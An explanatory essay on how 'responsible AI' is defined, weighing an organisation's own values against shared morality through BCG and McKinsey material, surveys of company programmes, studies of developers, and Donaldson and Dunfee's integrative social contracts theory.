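# Defining responsible AI by an organisation's values and shared ideas of right and wrong

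## What the definition says and where it came from

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence in ways that the people in charge can morally defend. Companies, governments and researchers all use the term but disagree about what makes a system defensible. Under one common definition, AI is responsible when it fits both the values of the organisation that builds or uses it and the judgements of right and wrong that most people hold across groups and cultures (shared morality).

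A bank might decide on loans using a model that has learned from past loans which kinds of applicant tended to repay. The model scores each new applicant, and the bank refuses anyone below a cut-off. If the bank has promised its customers a plain reason for every refusal but its staff cannot explain the scores, the model goes against the bank's organisational values, however accurate it is. A rival bank that never made that promise could run the same model without going against its own values.

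Shared morality does not vary from bank to bank in this way. Most people think it is wrong to knowingly steer a borrower into ruinous debt for the sake of the fee, so a model tuned to find such borrowers fails this part of the definition at either bank, whatever the bank has promised. A system has to fit both the organisation's values and shared morality, so shared morality can rule out a system that those values allow. In a 2020 article for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), six of the firm's consultants listed some failures of AI systems, including systems that offered women lower credit card limits than men with similar finances. A lender whose value statement doesn't mention treating men and women alike could do this without violating the statement.

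### How the wording changed

BCG, a management consultancy, has worded the idea several ways since 2020. Its publications show what it means by "responsible AI", but it sells advice on the subject, so they are poor evidence of what everyone else should mean by the term.

The 2020 article, which BCG's chief AI ethics officer Steven Mills wrote with five colleagues, described AI systems that "work in the service of good while achieving transformative business impact". That phrase didn't mention a company's own values, but the article later advised that a company's principles for AI "should flow directly from the company's overall purpose and values". A survey by BCG (2021) kept "in the service of good" and still left the company's values out of the definition. A VentureBeat (2021) column published that May included both ethics and company values, describing responsible AI as ethical, transparent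 and accountable, and also "consistent with laws, regulations, norms, customer expectations, and organizational values".

In September 2022, BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review published a joint report, Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022), *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*. According to BCG's announcement, the report defined responsible AI as a framework of principles, policies, tools and processes to ensure that organisations develop and run AI "in the service of good for individuals and society" and that the AI "still" transforms the business. BCG sponsored the research, according to Sayed's summary of the report.

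BCG's website now gives yet another definition of responsible AI: the process of developing and operating AI systems that "align with organizational purpose and ethical values, achieving transformative business impact".

The joint wording and BCG's own differ in whom the AI is supposed to serve. The joint wording names individuals and society as the beneficiaries and does not mention the organisation's values. The comments released with the report do mention those values, but as a means of serving individuals and society. Elizabeth Renieris, the report's lead author, said that organisations which treat responsible AI as an expression of their culture and values are better equipped to promote individual and societal welfare. BCG's own wording makes the organisation's purpose part of the standard and drops individuals and society. However, BCG's *How Can We Use AI Responsibly?*, on the same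 site, still refers to AI systems that "work for the good of society".

BCG's phrase is also ambiguous. If "organizational" modifies only "purpose", then "ethical values" could mean ethics in general, and the phrase has two parts. If it modifies both nouns, the ethical values are the company's own, and the phrase leaves out shared morality. BCG's description of its service suggests the second reading, since its consultants write a client's AI policies by looking at "an organization's purpose and values" and at the risks the client faces. The two-part definition avoids this ambiguity by explicitly naming shared morality.

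BCG has kept the business-impact clause in every rewording. Read strictly, the clause makes commercial success a condition of being responsible, so a harmless system that never made money would not qualify. Probably nobody at BCG intends that. The 2020 article presents profit as a result of responsible AI, a "both/and" opportunity, and supports this with claims about customer loyalty, margins and recruitment. But the claim that responsible AI is profitable is a prediction, and a definition is an odd place for it, because a company that finds responsibility and profit in conflict can't use the clause to decide which should give way. The joint wording at least included the word "still", which leaves room for some tension between them. The two-part definition leaves business impact out.

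### Why Mills starts from the company

The case for putting a company's own values into the standard begins with the people the company answers to. Writing with co-authors in VentureBeat in February 2023, Mills described leaders trying to balance employees, investors, partners and people affected by the AI, all with different and sometimes competing aims. A company that tried to take its standard from all of them at once would get contradictory instructions. It needs a fixed reference point, and it already has one in its purpose and values. In another VentureBeat article, Mills's colleague Tad Roselund wrote that responsible AI has to reflect "the underlying values and purpose of an organization", and that it may look different from one corporation to the next because their value statements differ.

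When Fortune (2025) asked how small employers should set limits on AI, Mills suggested that leaders meet to discuss where they are comfortable using it, then write down, informally if they like, how staff may and may not use it. "Ultimately, some of this comes down to corporate values," Mills said.

"Some" is the right word, because the premise about stakeholders supports less than it seems to. People can have competing aims and still agree about right and wrong. An investor in the bank wants higher returns and a borrower wants a cheaper loan, but both may think it wrong to deceive the borrower about the interest rate. Competing aims give a company a reason to settle on a way of choosing among them, but they don't show that the company's values are the only standard available.

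Mills does not treat an organisation's values as the only standard for responsible AI. In *Why AI Needs a Social License*, Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022) told businesses that following technical guidelines for responsible AI was not enough, and that they needed society's explicit approval to use AI at scale. A company cannot grant itself that approval by consulting its own values. The 2020 article makes a similar point through a worked case in which a luxury retailer's recommendation engine turns out to be pushing products at people on lower incomes. The review process is supposed to raise the question of whether those purchases might worsen customers' finances. That concern is about harm to customers, and it would apply whether or not the retailer had a value statement.

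### Why people say there is no playbook

In October 2023 *Fortune* held a panel on AI at its Most Powerful Women Summit. *Companies are rushing to adopt AI* (Botros, 2023) reported the panellists' message that nobody had yet defined responsible AI. Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who had been chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, expected academics, government and industry to work on the answer together, and called it "a 10 year journey, at least". She was asking for a lot, because she wanted to be able to look at a given system and say that it is responsible in all the ways that matter.

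The other speakers approached the term differently. Barbara Cosgrove, chief privacy officer of the software company Workday, said that companies were defining it for themselves, largely from their values and what the law allowed, and that regulation alone would not settle the definition. Workday's first principle was that its AI should not replace people. A company whose product is meant to replace people would presumably choose a different one. Karin Klein of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta focused on process, which meant following the data through an organisation and out to the customer, and testing along the way whether the system still fitted its builders' original values. Susannah Stroud Wright, chief legal officer of Credit Karma, said the definition depended on the business and what it was trying to accomplish.

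More systematic work from about the same time reached the same conclusion as the conference panel discussion. Ipsos (2023) interviewed British experts and found "no overall consensus on what responsible AI means in theory or in practice".

Complaints about a missing playbook conflate two shortages, one of which is a shortage of method. Mills told AIwire (2021) that companies "want to do the right thing, but no one really knows how", and the 2020 BCG article had counted more than 80 published sets of AI principles, nearly all without an explanation of how to carry them out. This shortage has eased. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, the latest from August 2025. It finds that the work has become more professional and routine, and that toolkits and guidelines are more widely used,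 although practitioners still lack training, organisational support and tools that suit their particular products. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the literature is a much better guide to what practitioners report doing than to whether any of it works.

The other shortage is of agreement on what would count as success, and there has been less progress on this one. The computer scientist Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, thinks there are plenty of principles but too few precise operational definitions and matching standards. Good intentions do not supply them. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for detecting and fighting human trafficking, a field where nearly everyone is committed to the same cause. Police investigators tend to prioritise detection and evidence,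 while organisations that support survivors tend to prioritise safety and care. The disagreement extends to the data. Features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, so somebody must decide how many people it is acceptable to flag wrongly. Do-Ngoc and Carmel conclude that a shared commitment need not produce a shared understanding of what responsible action requires. Fourteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they are enough to show that a company's staff could disagree about what its values require of a system, even if those values are sincere and well known.

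### Responsible, ethical, aligned, compliant

Writers often use these terms interchangeably. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a literature review, found that "responsible AI" is frequently used as a synonym for "ethical AI" and "trustworthy AI". Sifakis distinguishes three of them, and the bank's loan model shows how they differ.

Responsible AI concerns the conditions under which people develop, deploy and use a system, including who at a bank approved a model and who answers for its mistakes. Ethical AI concerns whether decisions and practices follow ethical principles, for instance whether it is fair to refuse someone because of their postcode. Aligned AI concerns whether the system's objectives and behaviour match the intentions or values people have specified for it. Legal compliance means that the bank and its model meet the laws that apply to them, such as those on discrimination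 and data protection.

BCG uses "align" to mean that a system fits the company's purpose and values. This can be confusing because the technical meaning is narrower, and a model that does exactly what a greedy bank wants is well aligned in that sense but may be quite irresponsible. Legal compliance doesn't guarantee responsibility either, since a lawful loan can still do the borrower harm that most people would condemn. Consultancies generally treat the law as one component of responsible AI. Bain & Company, for example, lists regulatory approaches alongside technical ones such as testing and monitoring.

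### Declared and practised values

"The organisation's values" can mean the values an organisation declares or the values its decisions show. BCG's *AI Code of Conduct* is a typical declaration. It pairs a company value, "grow by growing others", with an example from BCG's work, a set of guidelines that BCG and Microsoft developed for managers of AI products. A reader can learn from the code which values BCG professes and which cases it is proud of, but would also need the cases BCG left out, including any lucrative projects it turned down or took on, to learn which values it practises.

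The bank's declared value might be that customers come first. Its practised value shows when a manager has to choose the loan model's cut-off, knowing from a test that a lower one would bring in more fees and more defaults.

The gap between the two is hard to measure across companies, and BCG's surveys come closest to measuring it. In the 2022 survey of 1,093 executives, 84% said responsible AI should be on top management's agenda, and 25% had a comprehensive programme. In the 2021 survey, 55% of respondents overestimated how mature their programmes were. These figures count programmes, which are only a rough sign of values, and BCG sells help with building such programmes.

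What the definition permits depends on whether "values" means those a company declares or those it practises. If declared values count, a company can meet the first part of the definition by publishing a statement so mild that no system could violate it. If practised values count, a lender that routinely exploits its customers also meets it, because its loan model is consistent with how it already behaves. Either way, the first part does little to restrain a bad company, so the definition relies mostly on shared morality to do that.

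### Where opinions divide

Some people accept this but still think a company's own values should set the standard, for reasons like those Mills gives. One view in business ethics is that companies may choose freely within limits set by hypernorms, which are shared moral norms so basic that they override local custom. Others would take the decision away from companies and leave it to public rules, or to procedures open to the people a system affects. Some critics find the definition too vague to guide anyone, because two careful people could apply it to the same loan model and reach opposite conclusions.

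Defenders of company values and defenders of public rules disagree about who has the authority to decide. The view that shared morality sets limits depends on how much people in fact agree about right and wrong. Critics who call the definition vague think neither point matters much until someone can show that the definition would rule out a particular system.

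## The view that a company's own values should set the standard

Mills's point about competing stakeholders is one reason to let a company's values set the standard, but there are better ones. The most practical is that a company has to decide how a new product will behave before anyone can buy it, while legislators usually take up the matter some years later, if at all. Until then, somebody inside the company has to rely on its values to make the decision.

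Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes one example, a programme that the company's Office of Responsible AI set up in 2025 to examine new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember earlier conversations or operate a computer for the user. Microsoft's formal policies might not yet cover the risks of these systems, so the office gives product teams early guidance based on the company's AI principles. If Microsoft can't write internal policies fast enough to keep up with its products, a parliament has little chance of passing laws fast enough. Mills made the related argument in *Responsible AI to the Rescue* (2023), an episode of BCG's podcast, that AI principles are valuable whether or not governments regulate. The argument from timing is weaker now than it was in 2023, though, because on many questions companies can consult law as well as their own values.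 Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal rules.

Even a law would leave some decisions open, because there is no agreed answer for it to adopt. McKinsey, a management consultancy, discussed one such decision in an article for chief executives from about 2019. A team checking a CV-screening system for gender bias could require it to select similar percentages of men and women, require its selections to predict later success equally well for both, or aim for a diverse shortlist because the company wants a more representative workforce.

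A bank faces the same kind of choice when it can't both lend only to people who will repay and approve applicants from different towns at the same rate. Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two towns, and that 80 from the first town and 60 from the second would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 140 people. Every borrower would repay, but the bank would have approved 80% of applicants from one town and 60% from the other. If the bank insists on approving 70% in both, it must turn away ten people in the first town who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who will default. Better data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the difference in repayment rates between the towns. The bank has to choose, and one founded to serve the poorer town could reasonably choose differently from one that promised its depositors caution.

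A large company makes many such choices, mostly below board level. McKinsey points out that marketing managers and data scientists now make a lot of decisions themselves, guided by company values. Few employees have read a statute or a work of moral philosophy, but they already know roughly what their employer cares about. Written standards may also make them bolder. Grabmeier (2024), in *Responsible AI practices help companies create value*, quotes Dennis Hirsch, who directs Ohio State University's Program on Data and Governance, as saying that employees with clear guidelines on AI "can innovate with a lot more confidence". Hirsch was drawing on the programme's 2018 interviews with people who worked on AI governance in companies.

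Finally, people outside a company can cite its published values against it. Mills wants a company's principles to set out how it will and will not use AI, and what it will do when it falls short. BCG did some of this in its code of conduct. It promised to give clients the results of its algorithmic impact assessments, which review a system's likely effects, and to have its internal council produce an annual report. A client who never receives the results can complain that BCG has broken its promise. But a statement of values is useful only while it stays in force, and companies have rewritten or broken theirs.

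### How a company gets from its purpose to a decision

BCG and Microsoft have both described the procedures that are supposed to connect their values to their products, and the two are much alike.

Companies that take this view start from a stated purpose or commitment. BCG's purpose is "to unlock the potential of those who advance the world", which would fit almost any AI system. BCG therefore restates it as five principles and explains what each means for AI. "Drive inspired impact", for instance, means using AI boldly but with protections so that it doesn't harm society.

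A principle like that is still too general for an engineer to follow, so Microsoft also has a Responsible AI Standard, which it first wrote in 2019 and has recently rebuilt. The Standard lists what teams must do, and it is easier to tell whether an engineer has met one of its requirements than whether they have served a purpose. Some requirements apply to every AI model, platform or application, and others only in particular situations. For example, if a product holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users, the team must use techniques that keep the system from behaving like a person. The team must also set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people.

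Both companies put a council of senior managers in charge. At Microsoft, the president, Brad Smith, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. Its members are corporate vice-presidents from across the business, and it holds oversight meetings every quarter. Employees known as responsible AI champions help the product groups apply the Standard day to day.

A council that meets four times a year can't look at everything, so the company needs a way of picking out the hard cases. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a new generative AI product and an automatic process sends them the requirements that match its level of risk. A product goes to a specialist "Sensitive Use" review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

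- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine people's human rights, as computer vision in public spaces might restrict the right to assemble.

Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. BCG relies on an early risk assessment of each project, which its teams can escalate to senior leaders. Its staff can also raise concerns with an ombudsperson.

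The company then tests the system. Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks products as a hostile user would, and it ran more than 100 such operations in 2025. Other staff measure how often a system does particular unwanted things, such as producing hazardous content. The company has to keep monitoring the system after release because, according to BCG's code, problems can appear when the incoming data or the underlying software changes. Microsoft has prepared incident response plans on 13 topics.

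A council doesn't guarantee that any of this works. In 2019 Google appointed an external council of eight people to advise on its AI, and dissolved it eight days later. The BCG Henderson Institute, BCG's think tank, blamed the way Google had set it up. Google expected the members to work unpaid and meet four times a year, and left it unclear which projects they would monitor and which executives would act on their advice. It is clearer who would act on the advice of Microsoft's council, because its members run the divisions that build and sell the products. But unlike Google's outside advisers, they also have to worry about sales.

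### Why short value statements leave staff guessing

McKinsey supports starting from company values but warns that short, high-level statements often give unclear guidance. It gives the example of a hypothetical company that promises to build the best products and to ensure customer satisfaction. The company's developers must choose between a more accurate model that nobody can explain and a less accurate one whose decisions they can explain to a customer. They must also decide whether to collect more personal data, which could improve the predictions but would reduce privacy. The developers can't make these choices from the two values alone, partly because a customer might be more satisfied with either the accurate answer or the explained one.

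McKinsey advises chief executives to say which values come first and to use their business judgement when teams face trade-offs. This is sensible management, but it means that when two values conflict, staff follow the chief executive's ranking of them. An outsider who has read only the published statement doesn't know that ranking.

McKinsey also suggests working through examples until each value yields a concrete rule. One European financial services company matched its values to the ways AI might damage its reputation. It decided that AI could recommend new services to clients, but that a human must always be involved in advising people who are financially vulnerable or recently bereaved. This is probably the best example of company values working as their defenders claim. The rule is specific enough that an employee would know when it had been broken, and nobody could have deduced it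 from a sentence about caring for customers.

The company was trying to protect its reputation, however, and what would embarrass a company only partly overlaps with what would be wrong. In another of McKinsey's examples, a financial institution wanted to give vulnerable customers extra help. It found a way to identify likely mental health problems from their digital behaviour, but left this out of the finished system because of how customers might react. The institution dropped a feature that fitted its own values because of a guess about other people's values.

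### Whether written values change what gets built

The case for letting a company's values set the standard would be much weaker if developers built the same products without them. There is plenty of evidence on how many companies have responsible AI programmes, but much less on whether those programmes change any products.

In 2025 BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review surveyed 1,221 people in 70 countries and 29 industries. Of these, 85% said they were implementing responsible AI, compared with 52% who had a programme in 2022, but the share with fully mature programmes had risen only from 16% to 25%. Nearly a third of the programmes were less than a year old. Many companies had begun with policies and basic training and had done little or nothing about testing. By the respondents' own account, companies have written down their values much faster than they have adopted procedures for applying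 them.

The respondents were describing their own organisations, and BCG's earlier work shows that such self-assessments can be unreliable. In its 2021 survey, BCG compared executives' overall ratings of their programmes with their answers to 21 detailed questions, and concluded that 54% of those who believed they had fully implemented a programme had overestimated its progress. The detailed answers came from the same executives, so the true figure could be higher.

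The trend is also less steady than it looks in BCG's account of the 2025 results, which compares them only with 2022. BCG (2023) reported that the share of organisations it classed as leaders in responsible AI rose from 16% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. If "leader" and "fully mature" mean the same thing, the share fell over the next two years. However, BCG warned in 2023 that it had surveyed different individuals each year. The results also depend on the measure used. In its 2022 announcement, BCG reported that 25% had comprehensive programmes, well above the 16% it now gives for that year.

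BCG's commercial interest is visible here too, since its article on the 2025 survey recommends two of its own testing tools. The finding that nearly every company has started and most have a long way to go is very convenient for a consultancy. It may still be true, but it needs support from people with less commercial interest in the result.

In the 2025 survey, 87% of respondents said internal bodies were mainly holding their organisation to account for its use of AI, while 7.5% named external regulators. Someone who favours company values could take this as a sign that companies are governing themselves. But it is a problem for the argument about public value statements, which relied on outsiders to hold companies to account. The line between internal and external is also unclear, because BCG gives customer feedback as an example of an internal source. Nor do the figures show that law makes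 little difference, since a board may be asking questions because a regulator could fine the company. In the 2023 survey, there were more leaders among organisations under regulations that affected their use of AI, and 32% of these organisations detected AI failures, compared with 38% of others. However, many of the regulated organisations were in finance, insurance, healthcare or the public sector, and other features of those sectors could explain the differences.

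Ohio State's survey didn't involve a consultancy, but it was very small. Grabmeier reports that the university emailed data governance officials at US companies in early 2023 and received 75 completed responses, mostly from companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of the respondents, 68% said managing AI responsibly was important or extremely important to their company, and most said their programmes were at an early stage. Nearly 40% thought their company got "a lot" or "a great deal" of value from its programme, and nobody thought it got none. They ranked better product quality as the biggest benefit, ahead of lower legal risk.

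That last result would support the case for company values if it held up, but the survey had no question about how the programmes had improved quality. The respondents were also rating their own kind of work, and the few who replied were probably the most enthusiastic. Hirsch, one of the survey's leaders, said that a broader sample of businesses would have given a less optimistic picture. The survey shows that, just before generative AI came into wide use, some governance officials at large companies found their programmes useful.

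#### What developers do

In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, AI developers found biases "by happenstance" or raised fairness in chats around the water cooler. Studies since 2023 more often describe mandatory checklists, internal audits, oversight boards and risk thresholds that a tool must meet before deployment. Some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. These changes in daily work fit the claim that a company can turn its values into routine.

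However, more than 120 of the same review's 161 papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. More than 100 describe policies, processes or tools that are too abstract to apply to a real system. Practitioners in studies from 2024 and 2025 were still struggling to apply their own companies' policies in their daily work, several years after McKinsey told chief executives about the problem.

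Deng and colleagues also worry about symbolic compliance, where an organisation adopts councils and paperwork that satisfy outsiders without changing what it does. They cite research on American employers, whose personnel departments responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up formal procedures. Courts treated such procedures as evidence of diligence even where employers' practices had not changed. Deng and colleagues suggest that something similar may already be happening with AI.

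Most of these findings come from interviews, which 106 of the papers used, and people who agree to be interviewed about responsible AI may care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and most did not focus on generative AI. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, whose parent company has an interest in defending its own programme. That interest would tend to bias the review in companies' favour, so the counts that reflect badly on companies are easier to believe.

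*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents this problem at one technology organisation. The researchers spent about 22 hours observing work there in 2023 and interviewed some of the staff. The organisation's governance team had followed most of the usual procedure by writing templates and step-by-step workflows, training people and coaching them individually.

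The data scientists largely ignored it. One filled in a design template but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its templates afterwards, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that governance staff attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project, one data scientist immediately said there were none. Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Developers have heard so much about race and gender bias that they assume a project involving neither is exempt, and so overlook privacy and safety.

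The researchers studied only one organisation and worked from notes because they were not allowed to record. Still, an organisation like this one could easily describe itself in a survey as having a well-developed programme, and that description would be accurate but incomplete.

#### Reading a code

Perhaps those data scientists would have behaved differently if they had read the organisation's rules properly. In an older experiment, reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The rest read that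 the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

The participants then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one situation, they had to choose between copying data onto a personal hard drive to continue working at home and staying late at the office. The people who had seen the code did not answer significantly differently from those who had not in any of the 11 situations, and this was true of both students and professionals.

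The result is easy to overstate. In the situation about collecting users' data, 15 of the 29 students who saw the code chose one option, against 12 of the 34 who did not. The professionals differed in the same direction, with 29 of 49 against 26 of 56. Differences of that size could be chance or real effects that the experiment was too small to confirm. Participants were also only reporting what they would do, and could choose only between two actions and "unsure". Both groups had read that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment tested what a detailed code adds to a general statement of values, not whether stating values has any effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect.

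Knowing about a similar real case did seem to make a difference. One situation in the experiment resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an official test. Nineteen of the students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. The other students were significantly more willing. This is only suggestive, because students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

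Nahar and colleagues later tested a similar idea on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI. They built a system that wrote short stories about people whom the participant's product might harm, and designed the stories to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one story, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anybody uses it, until the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped inside for hours. Practitioners who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm. The researchers tested their own system and measured how people reflected during a session, not whether anyone changed a product afterwards.

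Developers seem to respond more to a particular person coming to harm than to a principle. Both results support this, as does the financial company's rule about bereaved clients. A company that wants its values to affect what it builds would probably do better to write them as specific cases than as principles.

### What if the company has bad values?

A company can follow the whole procedure and still do wrong. A lender's managers might sincerely believe that anyone who misreads a contract deserves to lose money. They could publish a purpose, draw principles from it, appoint a council, and test and monitor their loan model to make sure it found the customers most likely to misread their contracts. If a company's values were the whole standard, this lender would be practising responsible AI. A better governance programme would increase the harm, because the model would exploit people more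 reliably.

Supporters of the two-part definition reply that the lender fails on shared morality even if it follows its own values faithfully. BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, allows for this reply in the firm's code of conduct when he writes that its AI must have an impact "without inadvertently harming people or communities or compromising BCG's values". Harm to people therefore counts against a system even if BCG's values would allow it.

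The reply works logically, but anyone who gives it has to stop saying that company values are *the* standard. They become a way of choosing among options that shared morality already permits. This role is smaller but still useful. The bank choosing between its two towns needs some basis for its decision, and so did the financial company that insisted on a human adviser for the bereaved.

The reply also leaves open who would apply shared morality inside the company. If the lender's managers sit on its council, they will see nothing wrong with the loan model. Conscientious staff can misjudge it too. In one survey that Deng and colleagues reviewed, a representative sample of the US public gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did.

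Microsoft's criteria for Sensitive Use reviews partly solve this, because they concern injury, life opportunities and human rights and don't mention Microsoft's values. Microsoft says its principles rest on a human rights statement informed by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other documents. An employee who privately cares little about freedom of assembly still has to send the public camera system for review. Microsoft then decides the outcome. Biometric Update reported in *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* that the company has said it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, but the number of reviews doesn't show how often one ends that way.

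Shared morality is also less useful against companies that are merely indifferent. A company that promises almost nothing can meet the two-part definition just by avoiding what nearly everyone condemns. Defenders of company values can answer that promises are voluntary elsewhere in life too, and that customers who want their loan decisions explained can go to a bank that offers explanations. That is a fair answer for people who can choose, but a job applicant usually can't choose which system screens their CV, and may never find out what the company that built it promised.

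## The view that shared morality sets limits and companies choose within them

Anyone who says that shared morality can overrule a company's values has to explain where the moral limits come from and how much choice they leave the company. The fullest philosophical attempt is integrative social contracts theory, which the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee set out in a 1994 article and a 1999 book, *Ties That Bind*. Like the definition of responsible AI, the theory combines shared morality with an organisation's own values. It holds that a few moral norms apply everywhere and that companies and other groups make their own norms within those limits.

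In *Integrative Social Contracts Theory* (1995), Donaldson and Dunfee wrote about business in general, not AI. They gave hostile takeovers, plant relocations and companies' obligations to the environment as typical problems, and complained that business ethics had no theory detailed enough to handle them. Other scholars later applied the theory to AI. *Community-in-the-loop* (2022) argues for borrowing from business ethics on the grounds that research on AI ethics has paid too little attention to the business context and to deep conflicts of values in society.

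### The imagined contract

Philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau justified political authority by asking what people would agree to if they were setting up a society. Donaldson and Dunfee ask the same question about business. They imagine the citizens of all nations agreeing on ground rules for economic life, in what they call the macrosocial contract. Chung and Schiff, in *AI and the Social Contract*, distinguish explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Nobody has ever signed the macrosocial contract, and it depends entirely on hypothetical consent, so it has authority only if rational people would accept its terms.

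The people in this thought experiment already have a settled sense of right and wrong, which they grew up with. They want to be free to join different economic communities, each with rules that suit its trade, and they know that nobody can work out the right rules for an industry without detailed knowledge of it. Donaldson and Dunfee conclude that these people would let communities set most of their own norms, an area of choice Donaldson and Dunfee call moral free space. But these people would not let any community violate their deepest values, which Donaldson and Dunfee call hypernorms.

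Hypernorms are meant to keep the theory from collapsing into relativism, the view that a practice is right wherever people believe it is right. Substantive hypernorms concern basic ideas of what is right and good, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Structural hypernorms protect what political and social institutions need to function, including property and fair treatment under the law. Procedural hypernorms give members of a community the right to speak up about its norms and the right to leave.

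### When a company's values count

In this theory, a community is a self-defined group of people who interact around shared tasks, values or goals and can set ethical norms for themselves. A company, profession, industry or country can be a community. Its members have a real but usually unwritten agreement with each other, which Donaldson and Dunfee call a microsocial contract.

Donaldson and Dunfee call a community's norm authentic if it meets two conditions. Most members must actually follow it, and members must have a voice in the community and be able to leave. Without the second condition, a dictator could force everyone to follow a norm and then cite their obedience as proof that they agreed.

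This partly settles whether "the organisation's values" means the values it declares or those it practises. If a bank's website says that customers come first but nobody at the bank acts accordingly, the slogan is not an authentic norm and does not count. The bank's actual practices do count, provided the staff could have objected to them or left.

It also matters whose values the company follows. BCG and McKinsey describe a process in which executives decide what the company stands for and staff apply it, but under Donaldson and Dunfee's theory a norm can come from the staff. *Ethical AI at Work* (Bankins and Formosa, 2021) applies the theory to AI in employment and suggests that employees might come to welcome the automation of monotonous tasks but resist giving AI the tasks that involve customers. If most of them held that view, it could become a norm of the company even if no executive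 had written it down.

But voice and exit protect only members. On the most natural reading, a bank's loan applicants do not belong to the community that sets the bank's norms, so a norm about how to score them can be authentic even if none of them had a say. The theory doesn't clearly rule out a wider community, such as the bank together with its customers, or the whole country. Freeman and Harris point out in *Creating Ties That Bind* that "economic community" can refer to a corporation, a state or an ordinary community. If the company is the community, applicants have to rely on hypernorms or on the norms of some larger group they belong to.

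### The decision rule

An authentic norm is morally legitimate and binding if and only if it conflicts with no hypernorm. To apply this to a company's norm about AI, a manager would ask:

1. Do most people in the company follow the norm?
2. Can they object to it, and can they leave?
3. Does it conflict with a hypernorm?

If the answers are yes, yes and no, members of the company have to follow the norm. Under the "only if" part of the rule, a norm that conflicts with a hypernorm isn't binding, however popular it is. The "if" part, which is more controversial, means that an authentic norm needs no further moral defence as long as it doesn't conflict with a hypernorm.

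Two communities can have authentic norms that conflict, as when a company's practice differs from its industry's. Donaldson and Dunfee offer six rules of thumb, called priority rules, for these conflicts. The rules favour, for instance, norms that come from larger communities, are consistent with other norms, and are well defined. When no norm at any level covers a decision, the manager has to fall back on personal values. Dunfee called this situation unoccupied moral free space, and a company with an unfamiliar AI product could easily face it.

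#### A case inside moral free space

Suppose a company uses an algorithm to set bonuses and decide promotions. For Bankins and Formosa, one hypernorm is that people should be able to understand an AI system's decisions and know who is accountable for them. An industry could interpret this as a right to a timely review by a human. One company might then let its employees appeal to their line manager within 30 days.

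The hypernorm requires some explanation and some accountability, but it doesn't specify a number of days. A rival could just as legitimately allow 60 days or send appeals to a panel. Once the 30-day norm is authentic, it binds the company that adopted it. A manager there who turns away an appeal on day 20 acts wrongly, even if the same refusal would be acceptable at a company with a 14-day limit. Bankins and Formosa expect employees to see an obligation here, and to feel that their employer has broken it if they get a poor explanation or no human review.

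Their longer example is Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. Norway's national AI strategy, published in January 2020, sets out ethical principles but leaves companies plenty of choice. Telenor helped develop an industry declaration on responsible AI at work and offered its staff 40 hours of AI training. Bankins and Formosa infer that the employees probably see continual retraining as part of their bargain with the company. However, they relied on Telenor's public statements, which are evidence of its declared norms but not of whether most employees follow them.

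#### A case outside it

Amazon spent about four years on a system meant to identify talented applicants from their CVs. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) write in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that the company stopped when it realised that most of the data came from men, which had biased the predictions in their favour.

Suppose Amazon had liked the results, and a large majority of its staff, all free to object or resign, had been happy to hire people who resembled earlier recruits. The norm would have been authentic but still not legitimate. Donaldson and Dunfee held that racial discrimination in the American South could not be a legitimate norm even when it was an authentic one. They took a similar view of sex discrimination. Scherer (2015) recounts in *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* that they gave international standards of non-discrimination precedence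 over the laws and customs that then barred women in Saudi Arabia from driving.

The hypernorm rules out a tool that marks women down for being women, but it probably doesn't determine whether the company should aim for similar selection rates or for equally accurate predictions, the choice that McKinsey described. That decision would therefore fall within moral free space.

### How would anyone find a hypernorm?

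These verdicts are easy because hardly anybody defends the biased hiring tool. In less obvious cases, a manager needs a way to tell whether a norm is a hypernorm, and critics have attacked the theory most often on this point.

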